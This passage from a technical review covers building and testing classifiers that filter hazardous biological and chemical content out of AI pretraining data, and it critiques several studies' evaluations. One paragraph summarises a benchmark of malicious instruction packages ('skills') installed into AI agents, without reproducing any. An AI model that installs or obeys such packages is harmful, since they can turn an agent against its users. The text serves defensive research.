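Maiwald and colleagues' experiment on protein models supports broad filtering, with some reservations. They defined nested filters, from one that removed only proteins of viruses that infect humans to one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. Even the broadest filter left the models' ability to predict non-viral sequences almost unchanged. The loss on viral proteins grew with the size of the model but was very uneven. In the largest model, most of the loss in predicting the effects of mutations fell on one family of viruses, and two other families showed almost none. Unlike text filters, these filters could use a database that already records which organism a protein comes from, so nobody had to train a classifier to find the boundary.

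The right width also depends on who will use the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can screen requests and answers, so it has less reason to give up useful biology. The developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on such screening, so it may reasonably accept a larger loss. A developer could also offer a filtered version to the public and the full version to trusted users, as Rathi and Radford suggest.

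Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to get versions with and without such knowledge from a single training run. Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, added a separate module to a model for each sensitive subject and allowed only that module to learn from text on the subject. In models of up to five billion parameters, deleting the module worked about as well as filtering out the text. A broad boundary would then hinder scientists less, because they could use a version with the module in place. The method still needs labels to assign text to modules, and Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

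A developer who wants a broad boundary cannot get it just by lowering the threshold. If the positive examples come mostly from virology papers, a lower threshold makes the filter flag immunology, vaccine research and other technical biology long before it flags a plainly written hazardous page.

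## Testing and correcting a seed set

Held-out seeds usually contain the same accidental cues as the training seeds, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the classifier has learned to recognize hazardous content. Tests are more informative when they use documents in which those cues no longer predict the label. The developer can also use the results to decide which seeds to add, remove or reweight.

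### High scores on unrepresentative documents

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless test documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of the same model that does not refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. Given a written definition of the hazard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified the documents with an F1 of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier got 0.94.

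Only the smaller classifier needed little enough compute to run over the whole corpus, so the team tried adding the larger one as a second step. This made the filter worse. Filtering with both classifiers was supposed to lower the trained model's score on WMDP questions, but it slightly raised the score.

The team suspects that real pretraining documents differ too much from the model-written ones, and suggests that harm may be easier to learn from labelled examples than to describe in a prompt. The two sets of test documents differed in more than harmfulness. One answered general science questions and the other specialist ones, and a different version of the model wrote each, so a lead of 0.02 on this test is weak evidence about web pages.

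The filter the team chose, the small classifier alone, lowered accuracy on WMDP by 2.9 points. But the team had also used WMDP to choose between filters and to supply the questions behind the harmful test documents. It had used MMLU science questions in the same two ways for the harmless documents. The result therefore shows little about hazards outside WMDP's subjects. The team read samples of flagged documents and judged that the filter had flagged them correctly, but it describes no similar check of the documents the filter passed.

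The 98% recall that O'Brien and colleagues measured for their keyword list has a related weakness. Adding web pages to the test set lowered the list's precision but raised its recall from 98.02% to 98.21%. The whole rise came from the 1,027 positives among the added pages, which the list could not miss because it had already flagged them all. The other positives were WMDP papers and rewritten versions that kept the papers' technical terms, and the list came from papers in the same corpus. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that the list probably catches the vast majority of relevant documents, but they did not measure its precision or recall on the real corpus.

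Rathi and Radford tested their medical classifiers on a mixed set of papers and web pages and on a separate set of only web pages. F1 was higher on the web pages, rising from 0.856 to 0.894 for the token classifier and from 0.922 to 0.941 for the document classifier. These pages came from the collection used for pretraining, so they were the kind of text the filter had to sort. About a quarter of the classifiers' training documents came from the same collection, so the test did not show that the classifiers would work on an unfamiliar source. The scores may also be higher because web pages are easier to classify.

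Even so, the separate set of web pages was useful. When Rathi and Radford pretrained the token classifier's underlying model on more medical papers, the classifier's score rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on the mixed set but fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on the web pages. The differences are tiny, but a developer who tested only on the mixed set would have seen the improvement and missed the decline.

### Predicting the label without the text

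In one easy test, the developer trains a simple classifier on facts about each seed, such as its collection, website, date, length and number of headings, but not on its text. If this classifier predicts the labels much better than always guessing the more common label, a hazard classifier could use the same facts or their traces in the text.

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) applied this test to a popular collection of real and fake news. All the real articles came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier that received only each article's subject tag was right every time, because the real and fake articles had no tags in common.

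Verma then tried to clean the collection by removing the tags, the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles. A simple word-counting classifier still got an F1 of 0.98. Deleting the 1,000 words it relied on most only reduced this to 0.93. The classifier also reached 0.93 with just 543 training articles, which suggests the cue was easy to learn. The remaining difference was in house style, such as how reporters attribute quotations, and was spread over too many words to delete.

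A developer can remove some cues by choosing hazardous and harmless seeds that match on them. In *SafeBench-Seq*, Khan (2025) built a classifier for toxic proteins and chose harmless proteins with the same distribution of lengths as the toxins. A classifier that received only the length then did little better than chance. Khan reports the same for one that received only the proportions of the different amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The second result is puzzling because the main classifier did well with inputs that can mostly be calculated from length and those proportions.

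Passing this kind of test does not guarantee that a classifier will work on new sources. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the Ultra-FineWeb team) studied malicious "skills". Skills are packages of instructions that people install to give an AI agent new abilities. A classifier that used only the packages' format scored 0.49 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the malicious and harmless classes. Calling every package malicious would have scored about 0.44, so format revealed very little about which packages were malicious. Their text classifiers still failed badly on packages from new sources.

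### Holding out a source

To check whether a classifier relies on cues specific to one source, a developer can leave that source's seeds out of training and test the classifier on them. Wang and colleagues combined 9,740 packages from 11 collections. When they split the packages at random, their best text classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.93 and flagged 9% of harmless packages. When they instead held out three collections for testing, the classifier still caught 95.6% of malicious packages, but it flagged 62.4% of harmless ones and its macro-F1 fell to 0.67.

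The sources of the harmless packages are a more likely reason for the drop than near-duplicates. Macro-F1 fell only to 0.92 when the researchers kept similar malicious packages together, so that none appeared in both training and test data. But six of the 11 collections contributed only malicious packages, and once the researchers held out three collections, about 97% of the harmless packages left for training came from one collection. The classifier may have learned to recognise that collection's style and to treat anything else as malicious.

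When Wang and colleagues discarded malicious packages until the two classes were the same size, the false-alarm rate on the held-out collections fell from 62.4% to 43.3%. This did not balance the classes within each collection, so a package's source could still predict its label. A hazard filter trained mostly on negatives could instead pass hazardous documents from a new source, so its developer should report recall and false alarms separately.

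A classifier can fail this way even if it is accurate on familiar sources. Verma trained classifiers on some subjects from the news collection and tested them on others. DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned encoder, got an F1 of 0.9995 on held-out articles about the training subjects but 0.26 on the new subjects, where it labelled almost every article fake. A better threshold would have raised the 0.26 to 0.80, but finding it would have required labelled articles on the new subjects. Testing on later articles from the same publishers revealed almost none of this weakness, because the publishers' styles had not changed. A hazard filter tested on next year's papers from the same journals could pass despite having the same weakness.

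Khan held out groups of related proteins instead of sources. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless proteins, the best classifier caught 27% of toxins in a random test and 12% in the test on new groups. The confidence intervals overlap because the second test had only 146 proteins, but both simpler classifiers also did worse on the new groups. For text, the equivalent would be to hold out a subject, such as every document about one kind of pathogen.

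The choice of held-out source matters because a new source can contain the same accidental cue, or shortcut, as the training sources. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that question-answering datasets varied a lot in how well they exposed shortcuts, and that a dataset's value for training did not predict its value for testing. TriviaQA was the best at exposing shortcuts, but a model trained on it relied on them almost five times as much as models trained on some of the other datasets. A developer with several sources should therefore hold out each in turn instead of picking one that seems trustworthy.

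Testing a classifier on a held-out source changes the topics, writing style, labelling rules and share of hazardous documents all at once. A poor result shows that the classifier depends on something particular to the training sources but does not identify it.

### Changing one thing at a time

A developer can use matched pairs to identify the cue a classifier relies on. To test for style, the developer has a model rewrite a harmless web page as a journal article with the same content, then compares the two scores. If the score rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the odds rise sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5. Because rewriting can leave its own traces, the developer should also have the same model rewrite the page as another web page. Any change in that version's score comes from the rewriting rather than the journal style.

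To test whether the classifier responds to hazard, the developer takes a hazardous document and removes the content that would help someone do harm, while keeping the style and topic. The score should fall sharply. This edit is also safer than adding dangerous content to a harmless document.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed that experts make small changes to a test example, some of which change the correct answer, and that a language model get credit only if it is right on every version. For a hazard filter, a set could contain a hazardous paper, a harmless paper on the same topic, and a plain web version of each. A classifier that detects journal style flags both papers and passes both web pages, while one that detects the topic flags all four. Each has 50% accuracy but gets no credit for the set.

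The rule is strict, since a classifier that labels 80% of documents correctly, with independent errors, gets all four right only 41% of the time. Developers can use the scores to compare classifiers, but not to estimate precision or recall on a real corpus.

### Sampling what the filter flags and passes

To estimate precision and recall, the developer has to label random samples of real documents, including those the filter passed. The SafeLM audit labelled only flagged documents, so it could measure precision but not how much the filter missed.

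In the earlier example of a million-document crawl, the filter flags 950 of the 1,000 hazardous documents and 19,980 harmless ones. A random sample of 1,000 flagged documents would contain about 45 hazardous ones, enough for a fairly good estimate of precision. A random sample of 1,000 passed documents would almost certainly contain none, because only 50 of the 979,070 are hazardous.

That clean sample is consistent with a miss rate as high as about 0.3%, or some 2,900 missed hazardous documents, so the developer could conclude only that recall is probably above 24%. Showing that the filter had missed no more than 50 would take a clean sample of nearly 60,000 documents.

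A large language model can label that many documents, but the result measures agreement with the model. Developers can also look where missed hazards are most likely, such as among documents just below the threshold or in sources with few positives. If a keyword list runs first, they should separately sample the documents it doesn't flag, because the classifier never scores them. Each group needs its own estimate, weighted by the group's size, because documents chosen for looking suspicious don't represent the corpus.

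### Balancing sources

If a test shows that the classifier relies on source, the most direct correction is to give every source the same share of positives, so that the source doesn't predict the label. Verma makes the same point about the news collection, where no publisher supplied both real and fake articles, so a rule about truth and a rule about publishers could fit the training data equally well.

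The table shows how this could work for the seeds used by O'Brien and colleagues, in which rewriting was a strong cue to a document's label. It compares their training set with one in which a model rewrites every curated document once, regardless of label.

| Kind of seed | Positives / negatives before | Share positive before | Positives / negatives after | Share positive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
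| Curated documents | 15,231 / 59,041 | 21% | 15,231 / 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewritten documents | 45,801 / 18,575 | 71% | 15,231 / 59,041 | 21% |
| Web pages | 6,485 / 53,051 | 11% | 6,485 (each counted 2.11 times) / 53,051 | 21% |

The rule of flagging every rewritten document is right on 80% of the original training set but only 59% of the balanced one. On the balanced set, it does worse than calling every document harmless, which is right on 79%.

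The web pages needed a different correction because the team had too few positives. Counting each positive 2.11 times during training has the same effect on the balance as finding about 7,200 more, but it adds no variety. Discarding more than half of the web negatives would also correct the balance, but it would remove many of the harmless pages that best narrow the boundary.

Balancing sources doesn't remove topic cues, because most of the harmless papers in the balanced set would still come from WMDP's retain corpus, which excludes the hazardous topics. The developer also has to set the proportions of near and far negatives within each source, for example by making half of the harmless papers near negatives.

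After balancing, the developer can adjust the scores for each source's base rate, using estimates from the labelled samples of the real corpus.

### Finding near negatives

Near negatives are hard to find by random sampling, so developers can search for documents that resemble the positives and then check each one. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) used this method to train a search tool that finds papers with ideas useful for a given problem. The researchers gathered papers that looked relevant, judged whether each could help with the problem, and used as negatives only those that could not. Checking matters even more for a hazard filter, because the documents most like the positives are also the most likely to be hazardous.

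The classifier's own mistakes are another source of negatives. The developer runs it on part of the real corpus, labels a sample of the flagged documents, adds the harmless ones to the negatives, retrains the classifier and repeats the process. At the precision in the example above, labeling 1,000 flagged documents would provide about 955 new negatives that the current classifier gets wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues in effect did one round of this for their keyword list, since their web negatives were documents the list had wrongly flagged. They don't describe a second round using the classifier's own false alarms. Further rounds may help less, as the Ultra-FineWeb team found with its quality filter.

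False alarms show only where the filter removes too much. If the developer adds thousands of them as negatives and no new positives, the classifier may start to pass hazards that resemble them. These negatives can also create a new source cue, for example if most of them are news reports. After each round, the developer should recalculate the share of positives in every source and measure recall again.

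Some apparent false alarms will be labelling mistakes. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) trained a model to find sensitive or malicious documents in an organisation's files. Two reviewers checked 200 test documents, and in 15 of the 25 cases where the model disagreed with the original label, both reviewers rejected the label. A developer who added every apparent false alarm to the negatives without checking could teach the filter to pass real hazards.

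### Borderline examples and edited pairs

Dobrovolskyi also had GPT-4 write 6,400 borderline examples for training. Of these, 3,000 were dangerous documents that looked safe, 2,500 were safe documents that looked dangerous, and 900 were ambiguous in other ways, such as partly redacted files. The finished model wrongly flagged 2% of the safe documents in the main test, compared with 22% to 63% for four commercial models. But Dobrovolskyi did not train a version without the borderline examples, and the commercial models had no training on this task, so the comparison does not show how much the examples helped.

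Most of the training sources supplied documents of only one broad kind, such as software vulnerabilities or safe government guidance. A second test used 500 public documents, of which 400 came from sources that were also in the training data. Training raised accuracy on those 400 from 83% to 97%. It lowered accuracy from 100% to 82% on the other 100, which were all medical notes from a source that was not in the training data. The 18 errors were mild, because the model labelled the notes as personal information instead of medical records and would still have flagged them as sensitive.

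*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) provides better evidence for borderline examples, using edited pairs for training. In one task, a model has to decide how a second sentence relates to a first, such as whether it follows from it. People edited one of the two sentences just enough to change the correct answer. A model trained on 8,300 examples that included these edits reached 67.1% accuracy on edited test examples, compared with 55.4% for the same number of unedited examples and 64.3% for 500,000 unedited ones. On ordinary test examples, however, it reached 73.5%, below the 77.8% for training on 8,300 unedited examples.

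The edits also made it harder to guess the label from the second sentence alone. A model that saw only that sentence was right 69% of the time on the ordinary test, but only 44% after retraining on data that included the edits, because the same second sentence now appeared with different labels depending on the first. In a hazard filter's seed set, pairing hazardous and harmless papers on the same topic would likewise make topic a weaker cue.

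Edited pairs can teach a classifier too narrow a rule. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) used a simple mathematical model to show that when edits change only some of the features that matter, the classifier may neglect the others. For example, if every harmless version of a hazardous document lacks exact quantities, a classifier may learn to look for quantities and miss a document that is dangerous for another reason. Editors should therefore vary what they remove.

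### Simpler classifiers

Developers can also choose a classifier that is less able to exploit cues in the seeds, which was one reason Rathi and Radford used probes. Verma's results give some support to simpler models. On new subjects, the best word-counting classifier lost 5.2 points of average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above real ones across all thresholds. DistilBERT lost 12.9 points and did worse than the word-counting classifier in all five training runs.

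But simplicity was not enough, since another word-counting classifier in the same experiment lost 9.7 points. When Verma tested the models on short political statements from an independent collection, neither the simple ones nor DistilBERT did much better than chance. The classifier that flagged 62% of harmless packages from new sources was also a word-counting model. None of these experiments included a probe on a frozen encoder, so developers should test probes on held-out sources too.

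### Limits of rewriting and balancing

Balancing every source requires positives from each one, and some forms of text may have almost none. Suppose a developer has 100 hazardous forum threads and 4,900 harmless ones and wants a 20% share of positives. Each hazardous thread would have to count about 12 times, and the classifier could fit the data by memorising the usernames and phrases in those 100 threads. Discarding harmless threads instead would leave only 400 to represent all ordinary forum discussion.

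Using a model to write more hazardous threads would produce a collection of clear, dangerous text in many styles. That collection would itself be a hazard, requiring secure storage and restricted access, and many models would refuse to write the most serious examples. Rewriting proxy knowledge is safer and can teach a classifier to rely less on form. It is uncertain whether that carries over to truly hazardous text, because such text may differ from the proxy in content as well as form.

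Rewritten seeds can also contain new accidental cues. If developers make harmless versions only by deleting text from hazardous documents, signs of deletion become evidence of harmlessness. One useful check, from the 2019 work on edited pairs, is to train a classifier to distinguish originals from edited versions. If that classifier succeeds and edited versions are more common in one pile, the hazard classifier can use the same difference. The developer can then edit some hazardous documents without removing the hazard, so that both piles contain edited text.

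Even with balanced rewriting, the classifier learns only what a language model's imitation of a forum thread looks like. Real threads contain slang, spelling mistakes and off-topic replies, so the developer still needs to test the filter on labelled threads from real forums.
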